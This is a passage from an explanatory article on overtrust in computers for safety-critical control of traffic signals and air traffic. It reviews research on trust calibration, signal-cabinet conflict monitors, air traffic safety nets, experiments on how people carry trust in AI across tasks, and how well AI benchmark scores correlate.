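# Overtrust in Computers' General Competence in Safety-Critical Control

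## What does it mean to trust a computer too much with safety-critical control?

Overtrust is trust in a system beyond what it can reliably do. It matters most where a computer's errors can kill people, such as in the control of traffic signals or the spacing of aircraft. Psychologists and engineers have written about trust in automation since the 1970s, mostly the automation in cockpits, control rooms and factories.

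One everyday route into overtrust starts from mathematics. Computers are brilliant at it, traffic looks like a matter of numbers, and so it seems natural to let computers run the traffic lights and the planes. Laid out as an argument, the thought goes like this:

- Premise: computers are better at mathematics than people are.
- Premise: directing cars and aircraft is mostly mathematics (times, speeds, distances).
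- Premise: whatever is better at mathematics will do a mostly mathematical job better and more safely.
- Conclusion: computers should direct cars and aircraft, with people out of the way.

None of this is silly. But the word "mathematics" covers two quite different skills, and the argument slides between them.

### Two ways of being good at mathematics

An ordinary program multiplies two ten-digit numbers by following steps that a programmer wrote down. Barring a bug or a hardware fault, it gives the right answer every time. It does this because somebody specified the task completely in advance.

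Trained AI models, by contrast, now solve problems that research mathematicians find hard, without a programmer having written the steps. A model produces its answer from numerical weights adjusted during training, and a wrong proof can be as fluent as a right one. Mathematicians therefore check the result themselves or run it through proof-checking software.

The everyday argument for trusting computers with safety-critical control seems to assume that one machine has both a calculator's reliability and an AI model's versatility. Nobody thinks a calculator could run an airport, even though it hardly ever gets a sum wrong, and the AI models that look versatile enough to run one do make mistakes.

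Ordinary computers have run traffic lights for decades. According to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, a manual for American traffic engineers, every modern signal controller contains a microprocessor. The open question is therefore which parts of the job a given computer should do, and what should back it up when it fails.

### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will "help achieve an individual's goals in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A person who trusts a system expects it to do a given job well when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake.

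Reliance is acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so an overworked operator may hand a task to a machine she doubts.

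Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Lee and See draw this as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Placing a system on the graph requires knowing its capability, which nobody yet knows for a new system, so overtrust has to include trust that exceeds the evidence. A city that lets an untested program control its intersections has overtrusted it, even if the program turns out to work.

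High trust is not in itself overtrust. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See call this result unexpected. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but say this still needs to be investigated.

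In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley named two behaviors that go with poor calibration, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Lee and See's examples are the pilots who did not take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours with a faulty navigation system before it ran aground. Disuse is the opposite failure of not using automation that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers.

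False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley blame them largely on designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of dangerous encounters between aircraft and sounds falsely in 1% of harmless ones. If one encounter in a thousand is dangerous, a thousand encounters will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. With about ten in eleven alarms false, the people who hear them may well ignore the true one.

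They also call it automation abuse when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever the machine doesn't do, which can encourage both misuse and disuse. The phrase "people out of the way" in the everyday argument describes fairly well how this happens.

Calibration describes how much trust a person has. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity, that describe how well the person distinguishes between what to trust more and what to trust less. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system that fails once in a hundred tries nearly as much as one that fails once in a million. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or time. A person with high functional specificity trusts one function of a system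 and doubts another, while a person with low functional specificity trusts the whole machine equally. Temporal specificity concerns changes over time. A person might trust a camera-based detector on a clear day and trust it less in fog, or might judge it only by its long-run record.

The everyday argument has almost no functional specificity, because the trust is in "computers" rather than in a particular system or function. It also rests on little information. Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A record at mathematics is performance information about a different task, and a person who knows nothing else about a traffic-control system has no information about its process or purpose.

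It is reasonable to ask whether findings from cockpits and factories carry over to the control tower. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) noted that researchers were assuming that general principles of human interaction with automation hold across domains. It concluded that many of the effects on people's work "may apply to air traffic control as well".

### What makes control safety-critical

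Control is safety-critical when a wrong or late action can kill or injure people. Unlike a mathematical proof, a collision warning is useless if it arrives too late. The people at risk usually had no say in the decision to rely on the computer. For example, drivers who enter an intersection on a green light have not inspected the signal's software.

How much trust a system needs depends on whether people can correct its output, and whether they can do so before it affects the physical world. The system may only advise, as when software proposes new signal timings and an engineer decides whether to install them. It may act under supervision, as when traffic signals run automatically while staff in a traffic management center watch the intersection on camera and can change the timings remotely. Or it may act alone, because nobody is watching or because events happen too fast for anyone to step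 in. A supervised system can end up acting alone, without anyone deciding that it should, if its supervisor stops checking.

### Inside a signal cabinet

Most intersections with traffic signals in the United States have a metal cabinet at the roadside. *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023), a Federal Highway Administration guide, describes each part inside. When a car arrives, a detector (a wire loop in the road, a camera or radar) sends a call to the signal controller, a small hardened computer. The signal controller sets which movement of traffic gets green next and for how long. Its outputs go to load switches, which turn the current to each lamp on and off.

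The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* describes the timings with three quantities. The cycle length is the time needed to serve every conflicting movement once. The split is the division of that time among the movements. The offset is the delay between the start of the cycle at one intersection and the start at the next, and engineers choose it so that a group of cars released by one green reaches the next signal while it is green. At 50 km/h, cars cover 400 meters in about 29 seconds, so two intersections that far apart need an offset near 29 seconds. Where a signal responds to detectors, each passing vehicle extends the green by a few seconds, up to a maximum, and the green ends early if the detectors stay empty for longer than a set gap.

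All of this is optimization, and much of it is mathematics. But in the same handbook, the yellow light, the red clearance time after it and the flashing "don't walk" have fixed lengths, even in a fully detector-driven signal. The most common type of controller also has "barriers" in its program that keep conflicting movements from running together. Protection therefore begins inside the signal controller itself. However long the queue on the main road, the optimizing part of the program cannot give it extra green by cutting the time other people need to clear the intersection.

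Engineers also put a conflict monitor in the cabinet because the program or the wiring may be faulty. This separate device, which manuals call a malfunction monitoring unit or malfunction management unit, takes no account of queues or timing plans. Balke and colleagues write that it checks for simultaneous voltage on the lamps of conflicting movements, lamp circuits without proper voltage, and unsatisfactory voltages inside the controller. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* adds clearance times that are too short or missing, and the loss of the routine signal that shows the controller is working. If the monitor detects any of these faults, it overrides the controller and sets the intersection flashing. The Texas transportation department's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for malfunction flash to be red on every approach. The flashing continues until a technician has fixed the problem,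 according to a 2021 note to residents from Jefferson County, Colorado.

Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's manual, requires an independent flasher that keeps working even if someone removes both the signal controller and the monitor. A scheduled change to flashing must wait for an allowed point in the signal's sequence, and no green may go straight to red without a yellow. But the monitor can override the controller and force flashing at any moment. Separating the two makes sense because if one program both chose the lights and checked them, a single bug could corrupt both the choice and the check.

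The protection is narrow, though, because a conflict monitor measures voltages and cannot detect traffic. Jefferson County says that accidents or strong winds sometimes rotate a signal head until the wrong drivers can see it. Every voltage is still correct, but a driver may go on a green meant for someone else. The monitor also won't detect a bad timing plan if the voltages are correct, such as one that keeps a side street waiting until drivers lose patience and run the red.

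Sometimes a person takes the place of a conflict monitor. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interpretation Letter 4(09)-10(I)* (2011) states that temporary signals at road works should have a conflict monitor, but allows for engineering judgment. Some highway agencies had decided that a flagger who operates the signal on the spot, and can intervene if it malfunctions, is enough protection. Under the letter, a highway agency must be able to defend its reasons for such a decision if somebody sues.

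### The layers of air traffic management

Air traffic has a comparable division of labor, though on a much larger scale and not within a single cabinet. The concept for managing air traffic from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has three layers of conflict management, called strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance.

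Flow management belongs to the strategic layer. Before aircraft take off, planners compare the number of flights planned for a piece of airspace with the number it can handle, and change routes or departure times until the flights fit. This is a scheduling problem, and a mistake usually means delay or too much work for a controller later.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft in flight at least a minimum distance apart. *Conflict Solving*, a guide to controllers' methods, starts from the closest point of approach, the moment when two aircraft will be nearest each other. If they will be closer than the minimum at that moment, they may be in conflict.

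Two aircraft are flying at the same altitude on tracks that cross at right angles, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute. One is 40 miles from the crossing point and the other is 44. After *t* minutes the distance between them is √((40 − 8*t*)² + (44 − 8*t*)²), which reaches its minimum of about 2.8 miles at *t* = 5.25. Cruising aircraft under radar must commonly stay at least 5 miles apart, so the controller has to turn one of them or change its altitude. A calculator can do this arithmetic, but the controller still has to judge whether both aircraft will hold their course and speed, and which of them to move.

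If the controller misses the conflict, warning systems serve as a backup. SKYbrary's *Safety Nets*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, divides them into ground-based and airborne systems. On the ground, short term conflict alert uses surveillance data to warn the controller up to two minutes ahead, and the controller must assess the situation at once. Europe's ATM Master Plan puts this alert in all the airspace of its member states where radar services exist, along with other alarms, such as one for aircraft that may descend below a safe altitude. On board, a separate system warns the pilots directly, generally later (up to 40 seconds ahead), and can give instructions for avoiding the other aircraft. Pilots are supposed to respond immediately.

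These systems need calibrated trust too. Before controllers start using short term conflict alert, the ATM Master Plan requires training aimed at "an appropriate level of trust" in it. The training must cover how urgent the alerts are and the situations in which the system is less effective. This is a requirement for what Lee and See call specificity.

IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, cautioned against ignoring the differences between the layers when it commented on ICAO's concept. Combining them into one clever system that plans, separates and warns is risky because, much as in the signal cabinet, a warning system that shares the planner's data and assumptions can share its mistakes.

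The last layer of protection is harder to build for aircraft than for road traffic. When the signals at an intersection fail, drivers can stop and take turns, which is fairly safe. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the final warning has to direct them somewhere, and a wrong instruction is itself dangerous.

"Letting a computer run the traffic" can mean jobs with very different stakes. A program that sets splits and offsets behind a working conflict monitor can cause jams and tempt drivers into taking risks, but the monitor will cut in if the program turns on two crossing greens. If the program replaces the monitor, nothing will cut in. Similarly, a program that reschedules flight departures is backed up by controllers and two kinds of warning system, while one that replaces the controllers is backed up only by the warnings, which leave very little time to act. Years of good signal timings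 would be a reason to trust the program with timings, but not to remove the monitor.

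## Do people carry trust from one skill to another, and why?

People often judge how well a computer will do one job by how well it did another. This is called trust transfer, and it happens after failures as well as successes. In recent experiments, people expected an AI model's abilities to be more even than a person's, and they applied their opinion of a model to new tasks. The effect is only partial, and when two tasks looked unrelated, most people's expectations did not change. The everyday argument for computer-run traffic therefore depends a good deal on its second premise, that directing cars and aircraft is mostly mathematics, because this makes traffic control look related to work that computers already do well.

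### Expecting one machine to be good at everything

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used a trivia quiz to test whether people expect different things of machines and of other people. The 203 participants, all American workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and a partner's. Half believed the partner was an "AI system", and half believed it was a person with a name such as Anna or Felix. Only two thirds of the participants then saw the true scores.

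The researchers chose AI models that did about as well as the human partners in each subject. Even so, participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 on average, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback narrowed this gap, but after 16 sets, people with a high-scoring partner still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally good human.

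Kelly and colleagues also found that participants judged ability separately in each subject to some extent. A statistical model that gave the partner a separate ability in each subject predicted participants' estimates better than a model with a single overall ability. But participants thought an AI's abilities in different subjects were much more closely linked than a person's, although the true scores of both varied across subjects in much the same way. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

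The mathematics scores show this bias. Participants with a low-scoring AI partner at first underestimated its ability in mathematics but overestimated its overall ability. After one round of feedback, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount in all four subjects, including mathematics, where they should have raised them.

In Lee and See's terms, these participants had low functional specificity. Still, four trivia subjects are much closer to each other than mathematics is to air traffic control. The 3.0-point advantage reflects a high initial opinion of AI, not trust transfer, because the people who gave it had not yet seen the AI do anything.

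### How much carries over, and how much should

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied what happens when people move from one task to the next with the same AI assistant. Their 240 American participants checked sentences for grammar errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, and the task order varied.

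Before each task, participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant would get its next answer right. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and revised their estimate. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Higher estimates also led participants to let the assistant answer more often.

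Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational. Their benchmark is a user who resets their trust at every new task. I think this benchmark is too strict, because it fits only a user who is sure that accuracy at one task is no guide to accuracy at another.

 A user who suspects that a well-built system tends to be better at several things should carry something over.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose a system's accuracy at each task has a general part, common to all its tasks, and a part peculiar to that task. Let *ρ* be the correlation between its accuracies at two tasks, which is 0 if there is no general part and 1 if there is nothing else. A user who first expected accuracy *μ* at both tasks, and who now believes that the accuracy at one of them is *m*, should expect the other to be

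*μ* + *ρ*(*m* − *μ*).

If *μ* is 60% and *ρ* is 0.3, a user who leaves the picture questions believing the assistant is 90% accurate should expect 69% accuracy on the next task, and one who leaves the grammar task believing it is 30% accurate should expect 51%. Each 10-point difference in belief carries over as 3 points, which is about what Biswas and colleagues observed. Their participants therefore behaved much like rational people who thought the tasks were modestly correlated. Resetting expectations for each task is right only if *ρ* is zero, which would be an odd assumption for three tasks done by one assistant. These results don't show how correlated AI abilities actually are.

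Some of the carry-over may reflect general optimism rather than transfer. An optimist will finish one task with a high opinion of the assistant and start the next with high expectations, whatever happened in between. Biswas and colleagues found that each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial expectation about 8 points higher. Their main analysis allows for differences between people, which lowers the estimated carry-over from 4.3 points to 3.0, but two observations per person are too few to separate optimism from learning cleanly.

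Slow correction is a clearer problem than carry-over. Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, required. Suppose someone expects an assistant to be 70% accurate on grammar, as firmly as if they had already seen it get seven out of ten answers right, and then sees it get three out of the next ten right. Under Bayes' rule, they should now expect 50% accuracy, because the combined total is 10 out of 20. Someone who moves only half that far will still expect 60%, although the assistant got 30% of the answers right.

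### When the more capable model does worse

Outside the laboratory, people choose which jobs to give a machine. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes that choice with a "human generalization function". The function takes a question and the answer a person saw a model give, and returns how likely that person thinks the model is to get another question right. People then use the model where they think it is likely enough to succeed.

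In one example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The simpler model can do nothing else. The more capable one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the simpler model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the more capable one can do all of mathematics.

Say she has 100 questions of each kind. She gives the simpler model only the 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. She gives the more capable model all 300 and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If mistakes do little harm, the more capable model is still the better choice, because it gave her twice as many right answers. If a mistake can kill someone, it is much worse, even though the simpler model doesn't beat it on any single question. Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible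 for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, provided that neither is always right or always wrong. The proof does not establish how often it happens.

To see how people generalize, the study collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate.

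In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. The researchers then trained a language model to find pairs that would, and used mostly those. The full set of judgments therefore cannot show how often people generalize in ordinary life, but it does show which questions they connect. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry is likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom has little effect on expectations about arithmetic.

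Vafa and colleagues then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight language models, using a score that could weight wrong answers more heavily than right ones. With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

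This looks like a real-life case of the calculus example, but the evidence is weak. The margin is only 0.013, and the expectations came from a statistical model of the survey answers rather than from people judging these eight models, all of which are now old. The result does support the claim that a model's overall ability is a poor guide to how well it will do the jobs people choose for it, especially when errors do serious harm.

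### Judging machines by what people find hard

The best-tested explanation for trust transfer is that people judge a machine's ability the way they would judge a person's from exam results. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. A person who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones, so success on a hard problem is strong evidence of ability and failure on an easy one is strong evidence against it.

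As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a test-taker is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong test-takers solve 60% of hard problems and 95% of easy ones, while weak ones solve 10% and 80%. One success on a hard problem raises the chance that the test-taker is strong from 50% to 86%, but one success on an easy problem raises it only to 54%. One failure on an easy problem lowers it to 20%, and one failure on a hard problem lowers it to 31%.

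It is sensible to infer that a person who solves a hard problem can solve easier ones, and the designers of school tests rely on this. The inference can fail for a machine if the problems it gets wrong are not the ones people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success was not correlated with how difficult people found the problems. Yet people who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that are harder for humans. For every 10 points of extra difficulty, their predictions fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and by 6.5 points for a human. They also raised their expectations more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

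Projection can lead people to hand over too much to AI. Another experiment used an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both. After 60 rounds of choosing between human and AI and seeing the result, participants made a final choice for ten problems of each kind. The best plan was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would yield about 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI.

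When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it every job, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups were small (59 and 58 people), but the researchers assigned the presentation at random, so the difference is evidence that a humanlike appearance can itself cause people to hand over jobs they should keep.

The same reasoning fits the everyday argument quite well. If ability runs along a single scale, a machine that can solve a problem most mathematicians can't should have no trouble directing an intersection, which a police officer can do with hand signals. But Dreyfuss and Raux tested projection only within mathematics. They suggest that people see ability at mathematics as closer to ability at physics than to ability at literature, which would explain why so many of the pairs in the Vafa survey changed nothing.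 On that view, how much trust carries over to traffic depends on how mathematical a person thinks traffic is.

Projection does not always change what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors in one, three or five of its ten attempts. The errors were in the simplest diagrams for some participants and in the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

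More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents to 24 to 21. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid about as much as those who had seen errors on hard ones (23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance). Errors on easy diagrams did slightly reduce how useful participants expected AI to be in general. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate an unhumanlike pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. They give the example of calculators, which people rely on without confusion about their limits, even though calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at almost everything else.

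### The reputation of machines

Another explanation is that people expect automation in general to perform almost perfectly. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues called this belief the "perfect automation schema". In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), people at first considered an automated decision aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they were told why the aid might err. Knowing why increased their trust in the aid, even when that trust was unwarranted.

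This belief would produce overtrust in a traffic computer without any trust transfer, because someone who expects near perfection from every machine does not first need to hear that it is good at mathematics. The belief would also explain why the trivia players in the Kelly experiment began with a high opinion of AI. Unlike the everyday argument, it predicts that trust will fall sharply after visible errors.

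*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a related idea, the "machine heuristic", as a tendency to treat automation as precise, objective, rule-bound and superior at computational tasks. The term comes from the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. The heuristic gives people more reason to trust a machine with work that looks like computation than with other work.

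*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that their trust rose when the researchers made a task seem more objective. So people may well trust the same computer more when air traffic control is described as a matter of speeds and distances than when it is described as judging which pilot is likely to be slow to respond, even though both descriptions are accurate.

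Lack and colleagues argue that people credit today's AI models with the objectivity of a machine and also, because the models write fluently and display their "reasoning" step by step, with humanlike understanding. This resembles the everyday argument's confusion of calculators with AI models. Their account is plausible but untested, since they present an argument and no experiment of their own.

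Lack and colleagues call it the fallacy of composition when people infer from a system's strong performance at a narrow task that it is competent at tasks requiring abilities nobody has tested. For example, a clinician might assume that a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans is good at diagnosis generally, even though it may fail on rarer diseases or different patients. Lack and colleagues explain this error by anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing machines as persons. Many human skills rest on general mental capacities, so a person who sees the machine as a kind of mind will expect its skills to have a similar common basis.

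If so, making an assistant look more capable might make it seem more intelligent, and then more trustworthy. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested part of this chain with 270 American Reddit users. An AI assistant on a Reddit page displayed either just a summary of a post or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. People who saw all three functions recognized that the assistant could do more. They also rated it slightly more intelligent, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for twelve such tests (*p* = 0.043 before correction, 0.172 after). Trust in the assistant's ability did not reliably rise either.

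Participants who thought the assistant was intelligent trusted its ability more, and this was one of the stronger relationships in the data. But the researchers measured both opinions in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether seeming intelligent caused the trust. Extra functions had no reliable effect on trust. This is only modest evidence against the idea that trust spreads easily, because the estimates were positive and a list of three text functions is a weak sign of general ability compared with news that a machine has solved a famous mathematics problem.

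### When distrust spreads

Older research on automation mostly found that doubts about one function reduced trust in others, rather than that trust in one function increased it. In *Trust in Automation, Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), people ran a simulated process plant. Their distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the plant.

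Later experiments found that trust spread more widely across aids. In *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (Keller and Rice, 2010), participants in a simulated flight task used automated aids to help them watch several gauges. When one aid was unreliable, they treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated the unreliable one. Keller and Rice call this system-wide trust, because people seem to form one opinion of the whole set. Rice and Geels (2010) reached a similar conclusion with four aids.

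In a control tower, distrust that spreads from one warning system to another could be dangerous. If controllers grow used to false alarms from the system that warns of aircraft flying too low, they may also become slower to act on short-term conflict alerts, even if the conflict alert system works well.

Distrust can even spread between unconnected systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and others in which people who had worked with one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. Failures also seem to affect people's expectations about other tasks more than successes do. Vafa and colleagues used a statistical model to predict reactions to random pairs of questions. It gave a 46% chance that a wrong answer to one question would change someone's expectations about the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. Both figures are probably too high for everyday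 life, since the model was trained on pairs chosen to change minds, but the larger effect of wrong answers fits the older findings.

On this evidence, AI models' mistakes might make people wary of letting them control an intersection, but this may depend on whether people notice the mistakes and whom they blame for them. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 students used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to look up information and plan a trip. When Copilot failed to return what they wanted, they often blamed themselves for not writing a better request. If users blame themselves for a failure, it gives them no reason to trust the machine less, at that task or any other.

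### From quizzes to control rooms

All the recent experiments with AI models used tasks in which mistakes had minor consequences. Participants could lose part of a small bonus or, in one further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, get useless parenting advice. None tested whether people would trust a system with traffic signals or aircraft because it was good at mathematics. The older studies of process plants and flight tasks come closer to control work, but they were simulations in which nobody could get hurt.

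Higher stakes could weaken trust transfer, because people may think harder about what a system can do when lives depend on it. The people who make decisions in safety-critical control are also usually engineers and controllers rather than online volunteers. They may have been trained in what a particular system does badly, as Europe's ATM Master Plan requires for conflict alert.

But a mistaken opinion may last longer in control work. Biswas's participants were too slow to correct their opinion of an assistant that was wrong 70% of the time, even though they saw the correct answer after every round. Supervisors of a system that fails dangerously once in 100,000 operations will get almost no such corrections. If they start with too high an opinion of the system, they will probably keep it until something goes wrong.

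People may also judge a failure leniently because it looks hard to avoid. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) concerns software that looks for people in images from a train's camera, a safety-critical task. The paper gives reasons to think that evaluators consider more than the number of people the software misses. They may forgive a miss more readily if the light was poor, or if the person was far away or partly hidden. This involves judging a system at one job rather than carrying trust to another, but it resembles the projection that Dreyfuss and Raux found in mathematics. It could lead to overtrust in much the same way, because a miss is still a failure even if any human driver might have made it, and trains run in poor light every night.

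## Does skill at mathematics show that a system can control traffic?

Skill at mathematics is fairly good evidence that a system can do the parts of traffic control that resemble mathematics, such as drafting new signal timings for an engineer to check. It is weak evidence that the system could safely run the signals or keep aircraft apart on its own, because mathematics tests leave out most of the ways traffic control can go wrong.

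### When one skill is evidence of another

Success at one task is evidence about another when the two tasks share causes of success and failure. A person who drives a van safely in one city can probably do so in another, because eyesight, attention and skill at the wheel matter in both. Their safe driving is much weaker evidence of how they will drive on ice. Attention still helps there, but drivers crash on ice because their tires lose grip, which this driver never had to handle on dry roads.

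Passing a mathematics test may be weak evidence that a system can control traffic, even if success at both has some of the same causes. Suppose that half the systems a city could buy are fit to run an intersection, and that 90% of the fit ones pass a mathematics test. If the unfit ones are mostly bad at reasoning, perhaps only 30% of them pass, and a pass raises the chance that a system is fit from 50% to 75%. But if they are unfit because they mishandle broken detectors, which the test doesn't include, perhaps 85% of them pass, and a pass raises the chance only to 51%.

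### What AI benchmarks have in common

The best argument for inferring one skill from another comes from benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This agreement allows Epoch AI to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

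Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found much the same on a leaderboard from July 2026. Among 96 model versions with scores on all twelve benchmarks, one underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or jobs that take several steps with software tools. When Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks, that average explained 77% of the differences between models. People's abilities are less closely linked, with one dimension typically accounting for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

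So it is reasonable to expect a model that is good at one thing to be good at others. Participants in the Biswas experiment carried over 3 or 4 points in every 10 from one task to the next. If AI abilities correlate at about 0.7, the formula given earlier suggests that participants should have carried over about 7 points in every 10.

Part of the correlation, however, comes from mixing old and new models. If researchers gave school tests to people aged 5 to 25, arithmetic and spelling scores would correlate mainly because the older people were better at both. Epoch AI cautions that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations for the same reason. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half the variation in models' positions on the main dimension. Adjusting for date cut that dimension's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the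 sample was so small that the drop could be due to chance. Krakauer found that the main dimension's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when models specialized in reasoning arrived. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence at most.

For traffic control, the reason the scores rise together matters more than how closely they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly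 the same in both worlds. But if developers had never worked on a particular job, a model that got better at mathematics would also get better at that job only in a deep world.

Epoch's data offer slight evidence for the contingent world. After general capability, the next dimension in the data separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its Claude models were strong at computer tasks but unexceptional at vision and advanced mathematics. But this dimension was only borderline significant, and the post presents it as weak evidence.

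Even a perfect rank correlation between skill at mathematics and skill at traffic control would show only which models are better, not whether any of them is good enough. The model that is best at mathematics could also be the best at separating aircraft and still be far too unreliable to do it. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports in its running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the length of task AI can handle probably varies by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

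Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much if they are all alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It treated this as a limitation of current testing, since many benchmarks measure the same thing. None of the benchmarks in these analyses involved keeping real aircraft apart.

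### How control differs from mathematics

Mathematics and traffic control both require arithmetic, geometry and planning several steps ahead, so a system that lacks these skills will struggle at both. The two tasks differ mostly in what causes a system to fail.

A mathematician can check an answer before using it. If a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem at each attempt, it has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 50 independent attempts, and proof-checking software can identify it. In traffic control, an instruction takes effect as soon as a pilot follows it, and nobody can take back a green light after a driver has entered the intersection. Safety therefore depends on how often the first attempt is right, which for this model is one time in ten.

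A traffic control system must also answer quickly. An aircraft flying 8 nautical miles a minute moves 4 nautical miles during 30 seconds of computing, so an instruction calculated for its old position may no longer be right. A system that usually answers at once but occasionally needs a minute could get full marks on a mathematics test and still miss a conflict between aircraft.

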